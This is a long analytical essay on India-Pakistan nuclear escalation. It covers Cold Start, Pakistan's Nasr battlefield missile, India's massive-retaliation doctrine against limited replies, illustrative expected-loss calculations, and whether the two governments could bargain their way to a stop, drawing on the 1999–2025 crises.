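India's plan for a quick attack came out of the stand-off of 2001–02. Its main offensive forces were three Strike Corps, large armoured formations that were based in central India in peacetime and needed weeks to reach the border. Kanwal (2017), in *Strategic Stability in South Asia*, gives an Indian brigadier's account of the effects of this delay. By the time the corps were ready, around early January 2002, Western governments had intervened. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, soon promised on television that no terrorists would operate from Pakistani soil, and India held off. An attack on the families of Indian soldiers at Kaluchak in May gave India a second opportunity, but by then the Pakistani army had manned its defences.

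General S. Padmanabhan, who led India's army through the stand-off, asked afterwards why the corps that hold the border could not attack "from a cold start". The army announced a doctrine on those lines in April 2004, which became known as Cold Start. In Kanwal's account, each defensive corps near the border would release a division-sized force with extra armour, called an Integrated Battle Group. Four to six of these would cross at different points within 72 to 96 hours of the order to mobilise. They would destroy Pakistani equipment, take a shallow strip of land and stop. The Strike Corps would arrive later as a reserve.

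Pakistani planners describe a faster attack by more forces at once. Kidwai, the former head of the Strategic Plans Division, spoke in 2015 of eight or nine brigade-sized groups attacking simultaneously, and a Pakistani analysis that the Carnegie Endowment (2016) published puts the depth of such attacks at up to 50 km. Pakistan could temporarily lose 50 km of the Thar desert without much harm, but an advance of that depth in Punjab would take in Lahore. India could easily misjudge which advances Pakistan would tolerate, and V. R. Raghavan, a former Indian director general of military operations, thought the acceptable depth "will always remain" unclear.

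It is also debatable whether Cold Start was ever official policy. India's army chief said in 2010 that nothing by that name existed, and the American ambassador reported that very senior Indian officials denied having endorsed it. In *Pakistan's Battlefield Nuclear Policy*, published in the journal *International Security*, the public-policy scholar Jaganath Sankaran calls Pakistan's policy "a risky solution to an exaggerated threat", largely because India had disavowed the plan that the weapon was supposed to stop. That part of his argument became weaker in January 2017, when a new army chief, Bipin Rawat, said publicly that the doctrine existed.

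### Why Pakistan built the Nasr

After each early test of the Nasr, Pakistan's military said in much the same words that the missile would "add deterrence value" at shorter ranges. Nagappa, Vishwanathan and Malhotra (2013), in *Hatf-IX/NASR*, read this as a search for a middle option. Without one, Pakistan could respond to a breakthrough by Indian armour only by fighting on conventionally, accepting the loss or attacking Indian cities, which would be suicidal. Kidwai said in 2015 that he wanted to close the "space for conventional war" altogether.

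An article in South Asian Voices argues that the Nasr missile is meant to prevent an invasion, and that Pakistan would have failed if it ever had to fire one. The article adds that army corps commanders have no authority to launch the missile. Indian writers doubt that this could last. The Nasr has a range of only 60 to 70 km, so its launchers must come close to the front, and Kanwal expects officers there to be given the authority to fire at some stage of the battle.

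Outsiders also know little about the warhead. Nagappa and his colleagues measured the missile from photographs and found a warhead section about 36 cm across. A bomb that fits would probably need a long, thin design with about twice the usual plutonium, and Pakistan has never tested one. At eight to ten kilograms each, the 24 Nasr warheads in Kristensen and Korda's estimate would use 190 to 240 kg of plutonium. Pakistan's entire stock in 2014 was 150 to 200 kg, though its reactors have added to it since. The estimate of 24 is based on launchers, so it does not show whether a working warhead exists. India could still hardly plan an invasion assuming that Pakistan has no working warhead.

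### What a few such weapons would do to tanks

Tanks are hard to destroy with nuclear weapons because they are heavy, sealed and, in open country, far apart. In *Searching for Method in the Madness*, Nayyar and Mian (2015) calculated the effect of a weapon exploding 400 m above a formation with 100 m between neighbouring tanks. The first two columns below are theirs. The last column divides the radiation figures by nine, because tanks 300 m apart occupy nine times as much ground.

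| Yield (kt) | Tanks destroyed by blast, 100 m apart | Tanks disabled by radiation, 100 m apart | Tanks disabled by radiation, 300 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 190 | 21 |
| 10 | 48 | 290 | 32 |
| 15 | 64 | 360 | 40 |

Radiation causes most of the damage by sickening the crews, and the extent depends heavily on how far apart the vehicles are. Kanwal assumes a much looser formation, with 60 armoured vehicles spread over 10 to 12 km in each direction. He estimates that a weapon of 8 to 10 kilotons near the centre would destroy or damage 10 to 12 of them and kill or wound 20 to 30 soldiers. Another group could resume the advance in six to eight hours.

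Kanwal also quotes a much-cited estimate by the analyst Ashley Tellis that Pakistan would need 257 to 436 weapons of 15 kilotons to destroy half of an armoured division of some 500 vehicles spread over 15 by 25 km. Nayyar and Mian's blast figures give a similar number. One 15-kiloton weapon destroys the tanks on about 0.64 km², so covering half of the division's 375 km² takes about 290. Counting radiation as well as blast lowers the number to about 50. All 24 Nasr warheads, at 5 kilotons each and perfectly spaced, would disable crews across about an eighth of the division's area.

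These figures slightly overstate the defender's problem because armies bunch up, for example at bridgeheads across Punjab's many canals. Kanwal thinks a weapon used on a bridgehead would cause a hundred times as many casualties as one used over open ground, but he considers a bridgehead an unlikely target because Pakistani troops would be fighting at close quarters there. Supply trucks and infantry would also suffer far more than tanks.

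Sankaran argues that Pakistan would also kill and injure large numbers of its own civilians if it used battlefield weapons inside its borders. The border district of Kasur, south of Lahore, has about 1,000 people per square kilometre. By the fire rule used earlier, one 5-kiloton weapon there would burn an area where about 4,000 people live, and 24 would burn areas where about 100,000 live. Some or all of them might have fled by then.

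Pakistan might use a nuclear weapon as a warning even if it barely slowed an Indian advance. Nayyar and Mian suggest that Pakistan would fire one or a few to warn India that a major nuclear attack would follow unless it withdrew, and perhaps to bring in foreign governments. They find it hard to see the use of firing a full salvo of four at one spot, and expect Pakistan to hit one section of the advance and wait. F. S. Lodhi, a former Pakistani corps commander, described a similar sequence in 1999. Pakistan would first give a public or private warning, then explode a small weapon on its own soil as a demonstration. Next it would use a few against Indian troops on Pakistani soil, and after that hit military targets in thinly populated parts of India. It would hold some weapons back for use against cities.

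Pakistan's plan depends on India reading the message correctly and being willing to act on it. But India could not tell from an explosion over a tank column how many more were coming.

### The three replies

Kanwal sets out what India could do if Pakistan used two battlefield weapons:

- **Massive reply:** India carries out its declared policy, with large-scale strikes on Pakistan's nuclear forces and cities that would cripple it as a functioning state.
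- **Limited reply:** India answers with three, four or five weapons against Pakistani troops, ships or aircraft.
- **Conventional reply:** India listens to foreign appeals, uses no nuclear weapons and continues its offensive, perhaps with one or more Strike Corps.

He thinks the conventional reply is the least likely, because of the pressure on the prime minister, and that some nuclear retaliation is close to certain. He is much less sure what kind it would be. "Doctrine could very well go out of the window", he writes, and the decision would depend on the losses so far, the military advice, the public mood and the prime minister's character.

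Even a massive reply would leave India badly exposed. Kanwal allows that up to half of Pakistan's warheads might survive it, or 85 of today's 170. He expects them to cause "hundreds of thousands" of Indian casualties, which looks far too low. In Toon and colleagues' scenario of a hundred weapons used on cities, each weapon killed 270,000 people on average. At that rate, if 40 of the 85 reached Indian cities, around 11 million people would die.

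### The argument for massive retaliation

Shyam Saran, a former Indian foreign secretary, gave the best-known defence of the policy in an April 2013 speech, *Is India's Nuclear Deterrent Credible?* He chaired the National Security Advisory Board but said the views were his own. Saran (2013) called limited nuclear war "a contradiction in terms" and predicted that any nuclear exchange would "swiftly and inexorably escalate to the strategic level". If so, a small weapon fired at a tank column would begin a war on cities, and whether it was labelled tactical or strategic would not matter to India. Saran therefore argued that India should promise the same reply to every nuclear attack, and that Pakistan, expecting that reply, would not use nuclear weapons first.

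Saran believed that Pakistan wanted to stop India from retaliating, even after another attack like the one on Mumbai, by threatening to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield. He called this "nuclear blackmail". A graded reply would concede that a nuclear attack could be small and bring only a small punishment. Kanwal reports a similar worry among Indian strategists, who avoid discussing proportionate retaliation because it might make battlefield use more tempting. Saran's reading has wide support, and *Is India's Nuclear Doctrine Credible?* (2017), an article in an Indian defence journal, treats it as the classic interpretation.

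The argument depends on this prediction, which nobody has tested. Kanwal describes inevitable escalation as a lesson of the Cold War, but the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons against each other, so what they learned came from plans and war games. Dalton and Perkovich (2016), in *India's Nuclear Options and Escalation Dominance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, conclude that the question "ultimately comes down to belief". They cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who judged that no scholar had made a persuasive case that a nuclear war would stay limited. His judgment is a reason to doubt that a nuclear war would stay limited, but it does not establish that escalation is certain. In the case Saran describes, India's massive reply would itself be the largest escalation.

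### Whether Pakistan would believe it

A government can have good reasons to make a threat but no good reason to carry it out. Promising massive retaliation before a war is easy for India and may prevent a nuclear attack. But if a Pakistani weapon exploded over a tank column and killed perhaps a few dozen soldiers, carrying out the promise would mean killing millions of Pakistanis and inviting a reply on Delhi and Mumbai, and Pakistan's generals can foresee this.

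Several Indian strategists have questioned India's threat of massive retaliation. P. R. Chari called it "hardly a credible option" when both sides could destroy each other, and objected that punishing civilians on that scale would break the laws of war. Manoj Joshi, a journalist, reported that some Indians did not think a massive reply to a single nuclear strike meant as a signal would be likely or even in India's interest. According to Kanwal, retired Pakistani officers and diplomats seem convinced that no Indian prime minister would authorise any nuclear reply to weapons used on Pakistani soil. He thinks they are wrong, and that Pakistan's own threat may be a bluff.

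Defenders of the policy can fairly answer that Pakistan need not be certain. Even a one-in-five chance of losing Lahore, Karachi and Rawalpindi far outweighs the benefit of delaying a tank brigade for eight hours. But this reasoning works only on leaders who still have a country to lose. Neil Joeck, a former American government analyst, pointed out that a country "cannot be hanged twice", so the threat may not stop generals who think conventional defeat would finish Pakistan anyway. Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, seems happy for others to believe this. According to The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026), he reportedly said that if Pakistan were going down, "we will take half the world down with us".

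India's threat of a massive reply could also make Pakistan's first strike larger. Dalton and Perkovich describe a scenario that worries Indian planners, in which Pakistan expects this reply to its battlefield weapons and so launches a large strike on India's nuclear forces at the same time. Firing one small weapon as a signal and then waiting makes sense only if Pakistan thinks India might not carry out its threat.

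### The case for and against limited options

One remedy is for India to prepare smaller replies. Ali Ahmed, an Indian analyst, argues that answering at the same low level would allow the war to end early and keep India on higher moral ground. Two Americans, Evan Montgomery and Eric Edelman, go further. They argue that Pakistan would believe a threat of proportionate retaliation, would see that it could no longer use battlefield nuclear weapons to stop an invasion without suffering a nuclear reprisal, and would lose its cover for militant attacks. India would then have what strategists call escalation dominance, the ability to raise the level of a conflict in ways that hurt an enemy who cannot usefully do the same.

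Dalton and Perkovich find this persuasive in theory but doubt nearly every practical step. To strike Pakistan's forces with limited nuclear attacks, India might need to cover more than 100 targets and have about three times the warheads it had in 2016. It would need smaller warheads, more accurate missiles and constant surveillance to find mobile Nasr launchers, and it would have to do all this before Pakistan noticed the preparations and fired first. They also think Pakistani commanders could mistake a limited strike on their territory for the start of total war, which would leave India's leaders facing the same choice again after more deaths.

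Most of these requirements apply to hunting launchers. A single strike on an airfield or a supply depot is much easier, and India could probably have carried one out in 2016 with an aircraft or an existing missile. Dalton and Perkovich warn against relying on such a half measure, since a small warhead without a plan for what follows would not give India control of the escalation. They seem right that India should not expect limited weapons to win the contest, but a prime minister who had to reply after Pakistan had fired would be looking only for the least bad option.

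They would prefer that India keep its ground troops out of Pakistan, in which case it would have no use for tactical nuclear weapons. They allow that a return to "punitive" retaliation, the wording of the 1999 draft, might be more believable than "massive" retaliation because it leaves the size of the response open.

Dalton and Perkovich also consider the conventional reply more seriously than most Indian writers do. India could continue its advance while leaving Pakistan to fear a nuclear strike. This is militarily feasible because a few nuclear weapons would hardly slow the advance. But Pakistan's generals would have used their ultimate weapon without effect, and Dalton and Perkovich expect them to feel very strong pressure to use more.

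### A worked choice

A simple calculation helps locate the disagreement. All the numbers in it are invented, and it counts only the harm to India.

Suppose Pakistan has fired one battlefield weapon and has 100 more warheads that can reach India. If India replies massively, it destroys a share d of them, and Pakistan fires the rest with probability q. If India replies in a limited way, all 100 survive, and Pakistan fires them with probability p. Assume for now that India's losses rise in proportion to the warheads that Pakistan fires. India then expects 100 × (1 − d) × q warheads after a massive reply and 100 × p after a limited one, so it loses less by the limited reply when

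p < (1 − d) × q

With d = 0.6 and q = 0.95, a massive reply leaves 40 warheads, and India expects 38 of them to arrive. The limited reply is better if p, the chance of all-out escalation after it, is below 0.38. Saran's "inexorably" implies that p is close to 1, and if so he is right that a limited reply is worse. Someone who thinks the chance is one in four should prefer the limited reply.

The value of d matters as much as p, and 0.6 may be too high. If up to half survive, as Kanwal suggests, d could be as low as 0.5, which would raise the dividing line for p to 0.475. Lieutenant General B. S. Nagal, a former head of India's Strategic Forces Command, thought a second strike would have little or no chance of destroying mobile missiles. If he is right and d is only 0.1, the limited reply is better for any p below 0.855.

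The political damage from a limited reply lowers the dividing line. A government that answers a nuclear attack with less than it promised may lose office, and Pakistan may be more willing to use nuclear weapons again. If India's leaders count this damage as equivalent to c × 100 warheads, the condition becomes p + c < (1 − d) × q. With c = 0.1, the dividing line drops from 0.38 to 0.28, and with c at 0.38 or above, the limited reply is never the better choice. A prime minister who worried mainly about looking weak could therefore choose a massive reply even while thinking all-out escalation unlikely.

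But the formula leaves out some consequences of a massive reply. Dalton and Perkovich note that for much of the year the wind would carry fallout from Pakistan over India's farmland and large cities. India would also suffer from any smoke its weapons raised, and it would have killed millions of people. Counting these consequences raises the line again.

Damage to cities probably does not rise in proportion to warheads either. The first few would fall on the largest cities, and later ones on smaller places or on ruins. In Toon and colleagues' figures, the weapon over Pakistan's most crowded district kills 700,000 people, well over twice the average for their hundred weapons. If damage grows with the square root of the number of warheads, the 40 that survive a massive reply do 63 per cent as much harm as all 100 would, so destroying the other 60 saves India rather little. Damage could also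 grow faster than the number of warheads, if India could cope with losing ten cities but its hospitals, food supply and government collapsed at forty. The table represents this case by the square of the number. It gives the value of p below which a limited reply is better, with q at 0.95 and no political costs.

| Share of arsenal destroyed (d) | Damage grows with the square root | Damage in proportion | Damage grows with the square |
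|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

For most plausible values, the limited reply does better than Saran's argument suggests, unless India can destroy most of Pakistan's arsenal or all-out escalation is very likely. The same comparison applies to a purely conventional reply, which has its own chance of escalation and would do more political damage.

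The table leaves out how India's announced policy affects Pakistan's first decision to fire, which is the strongest part of Saran's case. Suppose p is 0.2, so that India expects 20 warheads after a limited reply and 38 after a massive one. If announcing a limited reply made Pakistan more than 1.9 times as likely to fire first (38 divided by 20), India would have been safer with the massive threat. India may get some of both advantages by promising massive retaliation and deciding later, provided Pakistan does not become too sure that India has left its choice open. The calculation also treats Pakistan's answer to India's reply as all or nothing, but Pakistan might fire two or three more weapons and wait again.

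### Indian thinking since May 2025

The fighting of May 2025 changed the Indian debate mostly because India avoided the problem. It attacked from the air and sent no ground troops across the border, so Pakistan had no tank column to target with the Nasr. The Week reports that officials in Delhi still worried about the missile, and describes battlefield weapons as the main source of fear during the operation.

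Indian leaders publicly drew a bolder lesson. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said on 12 May 2025 that India would not tolerate nuclear blackmail, and Anil Chauhan, then chief of defence staff, said later that month that he saw a lot of space between conventional operations and the nuclear threshold. Dalton and Perkovich had judged India's doctrine sufficient as long as India avoided large ground thrusts and major missile or bombing attacks on the Pakistani heartland. India has now carried out a version of those missile and bombing attacks without nuclear use, so Pakistan's threshold for strikes from the air was evidently higher than the cautious reading allowed. Four days of strikes are much weaker evidence of how Pakistan would treat an army on its territory.

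None of this has changed India's published policy, which since 2003 has promised "massive" retaliation for a nuclear attack. Meanwhile the army is becoming better able to carry out the kind of attack that Cold Start described. In July 2025 its chief, Upendra Dwivedi, announced new "Rudra" brigades, which combine infantry, tanks, artillery and drones and can go into action quickly. If India sent one across the Punjab border, Pakistan could target it with the Nasr.

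## Whether two governments could bargain their way to a stop

India's choice of reply turned largely on one number, the chance that Pakistan would answer a limited strike with everything it had. Leaders in both capitals would have some control over that number, because they could try to arrange a stop while most of their weapons were still unused. The argument that they could manage it has five premises:

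1. Both governments would rather stop than fight a full nuclear war.
2. Each believes that the other would rather stop too.
3. Each can tell that the other's nuclear use was small and meant to be small.
4. Command and communications survive long enough to bargain.
5. Leaders on both sides can stop without falling from power.

Strategists never settled whether such an argument works. According to Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986) in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, many in the 1980s thought that almost any nuclear use could grow into a global war, while others thought that leaders could control an exchange, or that it would end by itself once the combatants saw their own destruction coming. The American political scientist Stephen Cimbala wants scholars to reopen the question because he thinks who holds nuclear weapons, and why, now matters more than how many exist.

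Someone could find each of the argument's five premises plausible and still doubt its conclusion, because all five must be true. To use invented figures, if each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true 33 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, the figure would be 59 per cent. The premises are not independent, though, because calm leaders with working telephones would make several of them true at once. If all five were always true or false together, the chance in the first case would be 80 per cent.

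### Limits that both sides can see

Thomas Schelling gave the best-known account of how enemies might settle on a limit without negotiating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station's main advantage was that each person expected the other to think of it.

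Schelling thought that limits in war work in much the same way. A river, a border or a whole class of weapons stands out, so each side can expect the other to notice it. In the Korean War, American aircraft generally did not bomb across the Yalu River into China. Schelling used poison gas to explain why the line has to be simple, since both sides understand "no gas" but would have to guess how much, where and against whom if the limit were "a little gas". Herman Kahn called fighting within such limits an "agreed battle". According to Amin (2024), in *The Enigma of Pakistan's Nuclear Deterrence*, an article in a Pakistani journal, the two sides in an agreed battle need not state the limits openly, understand them identically or commit to them permanently.

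The most conspicuous line in a war between India and Pakistan separates conventional from nuclear weapons, and Pakistan would already have crossed it. Several others would remain, each with a flaw:

- **Only on Pakistani soil:** The border is easy to see, but nearly all the damage would be on one side of it.
- **Only against troops:** Both countries have bases in or beside cities, so a strike on a base could look like a strike on a city.
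- **One weapon each:** Both sides can count to one, but India has promised a massive reply.
- **No cities:** Both governments have the strongest reasons to want this limit, but in the crowded country around Lahore it is hard to say where a city ends.

Khalil (2024), in *Charting the threat of nuclear escalation in South Asia*, argues that negotiations cannot establish the limits of a limited war, conventional or nuclear. Schelling would answer that negotiations are unnecessary if both governments have the same limit in mind. That condition is harder to meet here because India's published policy does not distinguish between the use of one nuclear weapon and many.

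### Deterrence after the first explosion

A recognisable line only helps if each side has a reason not to cross it. Intra-war deterrence is the attempt to supply that reason after fighting, or nuclear use, has begun. It depends on what each government has held back. If Pakistan had fired one Nasr, it would still have about 169 warheads and India would have all 190. Schelling pointed out that a city still standing is a kind of hostage. Once an enemy has destroyed it, the country that lost it has one less reason to hold back. On this reasoning, a massive Indian reply would deprive India of its best means of making Pakistan stop.

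Intra-war deterrence requires a government to convince its enemy both that worse will follow if the enemy goes on and that nothing will follow if the enemy stops, and these aims conflict. *Can Nuclear War Stay Limited?* (Costlow 2023) uses as an epigraph Henry Kissinger's remark about this difficulty with the Soviet Union. Kissinger said the United States wanted Moscow to fear that a war might get out of hand, but also wanted to persuade Moscow not to let it. He was fairly hopeful, and thought Soviet leaders would be "looking for excuses not to escalate".

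Kidwai, who set out Pakistan's four nuclear thresholds, has claimed that Pakistan already has intra-war deterrence because it has merged its nuclear and conventional strategies. Sood calls this "much too sanguine and self-congratulatory". The claim is based on the 2019 crisis, which never came close to nuclear use.

### Wanting to stop, and believing it of the other side

Both governments would almost certainly prefer stopping to a full nuclear war. Garg argues in *Positive Prospects for Limited War in South Asia*, published in an Indian defence journal in 2011, that Pakistan's army is not suicidal, because its fortunes depend more closely on the country's survival than any other institution's do. He also cites the "avian paradox", a term three scholars of the region's crises use for the tendency of hawks to become doves when they have to make the actual decision. The main exception would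 be generals who believed they had already lost the country.

But governments that want to stop must still agree on the terms. Khan's *Limited War Under the Nuclear Umbrella and its Implications for South Asia* quotes the American political scientist Robert Osgood's definition of limited war, which requires aims that a negotiated settlement can accommodate. After a nuclear strike on an Indian tank column, Pakistan would want the Indian army to leave, and India would not want it to look as though a nuclear weapon had driven its army out. Each might therefore fire once more in the hope of better terms, even though it would accept the other's terms rather than lose its cities.

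Schelling compared this kind of contest to standing on a curved slope with some risk of slipping. The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* adds fog, so a government can learn how steep the slope is only by taking another step.

It is harder for each government to be sure that the other wants to stop. How sure it needs to be depends on what it could gain by striking first. Suppose one side thinks there is a chance r that the other is about to fire its whole arsenal. If it waits, it can expect on average a share r of that arsenal to arrive. If it strikes at once and destroys a share d, the other side will presumably fire what is left, which is 1 − d. Waiting is safer when

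r < 1 − d

A government that could destroy half the enemy's weapons by striking first is safer waiting unless an attack is more likely than not. If it could destroy only a tenth, it should wait unless it is at least 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming. Hard-to-find mobile missiles therefore make it easier for two distrustful governments to stop, while better surveillance and more accurate missiles make it harder.

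Each side's estimate of r depends on the other's. Schelling's example was an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he fears the other will shoot out of the same fear.

Sood recounts that in the 2019 crisis, Indian officials told the American secretary of state that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack, while Pakistan's army chief told the US national security adviser that India had moved first to deploy its nuclear weapons. Both sides may have been afraid, or they may have been trying to get Washington's attention. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, write that Pakistani leaders saw no real threat that India would fit nuclear warheads to its missiles. Moeed Yusuf became Pakistan's national security adviser after the crisis, so he could have heard what its leaders had thought, but he also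 had a reason to present them as level-headed.

### Whether a small strike would look small

Pakistan tried to send a message through deliberate restraint in February 2019. After India's raid on Balakot, Yusuf and Zeb write, Pakistan's leaders decided that their aircraft would lock on to five targets in daylight, photograph them and drop weapons 500 yards away. By Amin's account, the pilots re-aimed the weapons at open ground just before impact, and Pakistan later released videos to prove that it had deliberately spared the real targets.

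Yusuf and Zeb also describe how Pakistani leaders waited until morning to find out what India had hit at Balakot, although nobody could be sure the raid was over. That patience is encouraging, but a government that had just learned of a nuclear explosion would have much more reason to act quickly and much less reliable information from the area.

India explained its limits more directly on 7 May 2025, after striking nine sites in 25 minutes. The Indian army's director general of military operations told his Pakistani counterpart that India had hit only terrorist targets and that the operation was over unless Pakistan escalated. Sood thinks both sides could have claimed success at that point. Pakistan retaliated anyway, and the fighting went on for three more days.

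Pakistan could recognise a limit and still refuse to let India strike last. In both 2019 and 2025, the fighting ended only after each side had hit the other and could claim a victory. If a nuclear exchange followed that pattern, the most likely point for it to stop would be after India had replied, and the two governments might find it easier to settle on one weapon each than on one unanswered strike. Stopping there would still require Pakistan to accept a nuclear strike without retaliating.

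### What has to keep working

In 1981 the Australian strategist Desmond Ball published *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* through the International Institute for Strategic Studies. He argued against the American idea of fighting a nuclear war in measured steps. The Christian Science Monitor article *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'* reported that the Reagan administration was then planning to spend $18 billion over five years on command and communications to make this possible.

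Ball's case was mostly about equipment. Retaliating massively takes little more than a surviving commander who can send one order. Fighting in measured steps also requires leaders to know what has exploded where, to send detailed new orders and to talk to the enemy. The radars, antennas and command posts for this are mostly large, fixed and easy to destroy. Lin's 1983 condensation of the study, which circulated on an early computer mailing list, lists further weaknesses:

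- A nuclear explosion can produce an electromagnetic pulse, a brief burst of radiation that burns out unprotected electronics.
- The American terminals of the hotline to Moscow were in the command centres, so an attack on Washington would have cut the line when leaders most needed it.
- Two per cent of the Soviet Union's warheads could have left the United States unable to carry out a coordinated, measured response.
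- Leaders who expected to lose contact with their forces soon would be inclined to use them first.

Ball also argued that it takes two to keep a war limited, and that Soviet doctrine showed no interest in doing so.

Ball's claim was narrower than people sometimes remember. He was writing about attacks between the superpowers' homelands, not a nuclear battle in Europe, and he did not argue that one or even a few explosions would bring down the American system. The newspaper report *Doubts about nuclear war abilities* quotes a passage from the institute's own annual survey that expresses doubt that leaders could keep full control beyond 50 to 100 detonations. Of the four invented exchanges between India and Pakistan, only the one with a hundred weapons on cities reaches that range. Ball's study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a long nuclear war could be fought in careful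 stages, but much weaker evidence that two governments could not stop after two or three explosions.

India and Pakistan could lose control sooner than the superpowers, however, because they have fewer command posts and the distances are shorter. The telephone line between their directors general of military operations runs between army headquarters in New Delhi and Rawalpindi. A single weapon on either city could destroy one end of the line and kill the people with the authority to agree to a stop. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, a paper on nuclear command and communications, the growing vulnerability of these systems outside the United States is a greater danger than the ageing of the American one.

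Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles, so in peacetime a unit that lost contact with its commanders would have nothing ready to fire. After a first nuclear strike, though, Pakistan would presumably have mounted many warheads on missiles and dispersed the missiles.

### Distance and time

Rabia Akhtar (2025), a Pakistani scholar of nuclear policy, thinks the conditions for bargaining would not exist at all. In *Escalation Gone Meta*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published four days after the May 2025 ceasefire, she called limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan "a dangerous illusion". She argued that there is "virtually no escalatory buffer" because the two countries are too close together, their forces are on high alert, and Pakistan's full-spectrum deterrence ties every level of fighting to nuclear weapons. If she is right, the escalation ladder is the wrong model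 for South Asia, because it assumes that a government can pause between steps to think.

The point about alert is the weakest of the three. Akhtar notes that neither country signalled a higher nuclear alert during the crisis, and Yusuf and Zeb find no public evidence that Pakistan began preparing its weapons for use in any of the five crises they studied. Akhtar's argument would be stronger for the hours after a first explosion, when both sides would be hurrying to ready their forces.

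A missile can fly between the two capitals in seven minutes, which is far too short for bargaining. But leaders have to decide within those minutes only if they believe they could not retaliate afterwards. A government with missiles that would survive an attack can take an hour or a day to answer, and India's promise to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation depends on being able to do so. Short flight times are most dangerous when leaders fear for their own lives or for weapons that the enemy can find. A strike on troops in the desert would not create that fear by itself, although one on Rawalpindi might.

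### Direct lines between the capitals

India and Pakistan have had ways to talk to each other throughout their crises but have often not used them. The table draws on accounts by Sood and by Yusuf and Zeb.

| Crisis | Direct contact | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The prime ministers spoke by telephone on 24 and 28 May, military operations chiefs talked, and two private envoys carried messages | Pakistan kept denying that its soldiers were involved |
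| 2001–02 | Routine notices only, such as lists of nuclear sites and warnings of missile tests | The operations chiefs' hotline was out of use, and India recalled its high commissioner |
| 2008 | The operations chiefs spoke on 28 December, a month after the attacks | A hoax caller convinced Pakistan's president that India was about to attack |
| 2016 | India's operations chief told his counterpart that the raid was over | Pakistan denied that there had been a raid |
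| 2019 | India offered to pass on any urgent message through its high commissioner | India refused Prime Minister Imran Khan's attempt to speak to Narendra Modi |
| 2025 | The operations chiefs were in contact after India's first strikes and again before the ceasefire | Three days of fighting separated the two contacts |

The hoax call of 28 November 2008 is the most worrying of these episodes. A jailed al-Qaeda operative telephoned President Asif Ali Zardari, pretended to be India's foreign minister and threatened an imminent attack. Pakistan's military made extra preparations. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed only hours later that the call was fake. In a nuclear exchange, a leader who received an offer to stop would have to check that it was genuine, and might have little time to do so.

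An open line does not help much if the two sides use it to mislead each other. In 1999 the two prime ministers spoke directly, and Pakistan's Nawaz Sharif told India's Atal Bihari Vajpayee that the Pakistani army was not involved in the intrusion. Indian intelligence had recorded Pakistani generals discussing the operation, and India sent Sharif the transcripts through the private envoys, partly because it suspected that he did not know the full story. Messages between prime ministers are less useful if the army can overrule the sender.

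The contacts that worked best carried short, prepared messages between people who already knew the procedure. The two governments exchanged their lists of nuclear sites on 1 January 2002, while their armies were massing on the border. They have since agreed to notify each other before ballistic missile tests and, in 2007, to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents. No comparable procedure exists for stopping a nuclear war. Yusuf and Zeb think a telephone line is not enough without structured procedures in regular use.

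In most of these crises, the important messages between India and Pakistan went through other governments, especially that of the United States. This has worked reasonably well, but it leaves the two countries dependent on a third government being alert, willing to help and believed by both.

### Stopping without falling from power

Leaders have found it easier to stop when each could tell a different story about what happened. In 2016 India announced that its commandos had raided across the Line of Control. Pakistan denied it, which spared the Pakistani government any pressure to retaliate. In 2019 Pakistan returned a captured Indian pilot. Khan presented this as a peace gesture, to applause from both sides of Pakistan's parliament, while Modi told voters that India had forced Pakistan to release him. Sood calls these accounts face-savers and thinks any way out of a crisis needs one.

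The stories also make the next crisis harder to stop. Yusuf and Zeb describe a "commitment trap" in which a government that boasts of having taught the enemy a lesson has to do more after the next attack. In 2019 Modi's government was weeks from an election, and in 2025 parts of the Indian media demanded a final war. After the May 2025 ceasefire, senior Indian officials suffered heavy abuse online, although India had lost far less than it would in any nuclear exchange.

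No government could deny a nuclear explosion the way Pakistan denied the 2016 raid. Ball expected the public in such a war either to demand revenge or to recoil from the loss of life, and it is hard to say which the Indian public would do. He also expected officers and officials to lobby for their preferred response or quietly obstruct decisions they disliked.

Garg proposes that leaders choose in advance several points at which they could end a war and describe the result as satisfactory. He was thinking of a conventional war, but the idea might extend to a nuclear one. If India answered a Pakistani strike on its tanks with one weapon and then withdrew, Pakistan's army could claim to have stopped an invasion and India's government could claim to have punished nuclear use. Both claims would be partly true. But Indian leaders have spent years promising a massive reply and rejecting nuclear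 blackmail, so the government's opponents could attack the limited response and withdrawal simply by quoting those statements.

### How much the record of restraint proves

Sood finds that leaders on both sides were more careful with nuclear threats than people commonly recognise. Yusuf and Zeb look at the crises from the opposite side and reach a similar conclusion. They think that most of what outsiders called nuclear signalling was "noise", meant to put the adversary and foreign governments on notice, and that it has become less provocative from one crisis to the next. The Indian news site The Wire also notes that there was little explicit nuclear signalling in May 2025. An analysis for the think tank BASIC suggests that Pakistan chose not to escalate further in 2025 because it had already shown that its conventional forces could deter India.

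This record is good evidence that leaders in both countries dislike risk, can keep to unwritten limits, and will take a way out that lets them claim success. It is weak evidence of what they would do after a nuclear explosion, because fear of one was largely what held them back. Yusuf and Zeb themselves call the episodes crises in a nuclearised environment and not, strictly speaking, nuclear crises.

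Garg is among those most confident that a war could stay limited. One reason he gives is that India's promise of massive retaliation means any nuclear use would bring catastrophe. His argument for limits below the nuclear threshold thus assumes that there would be none above it. Khan, who was working at Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division when he wrote, doubted that limits would hold even below it.

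Restraint in one crisis can also make governments less cautious in the next. Amin argues that Pakistan "under-responded" in 2019 and that each mild reply makes Indian planners more confident that they can use force safely. If he is right, repeated restraint could lead both sides to start the next war closer to the nuclear threshold.

### What would have to be true

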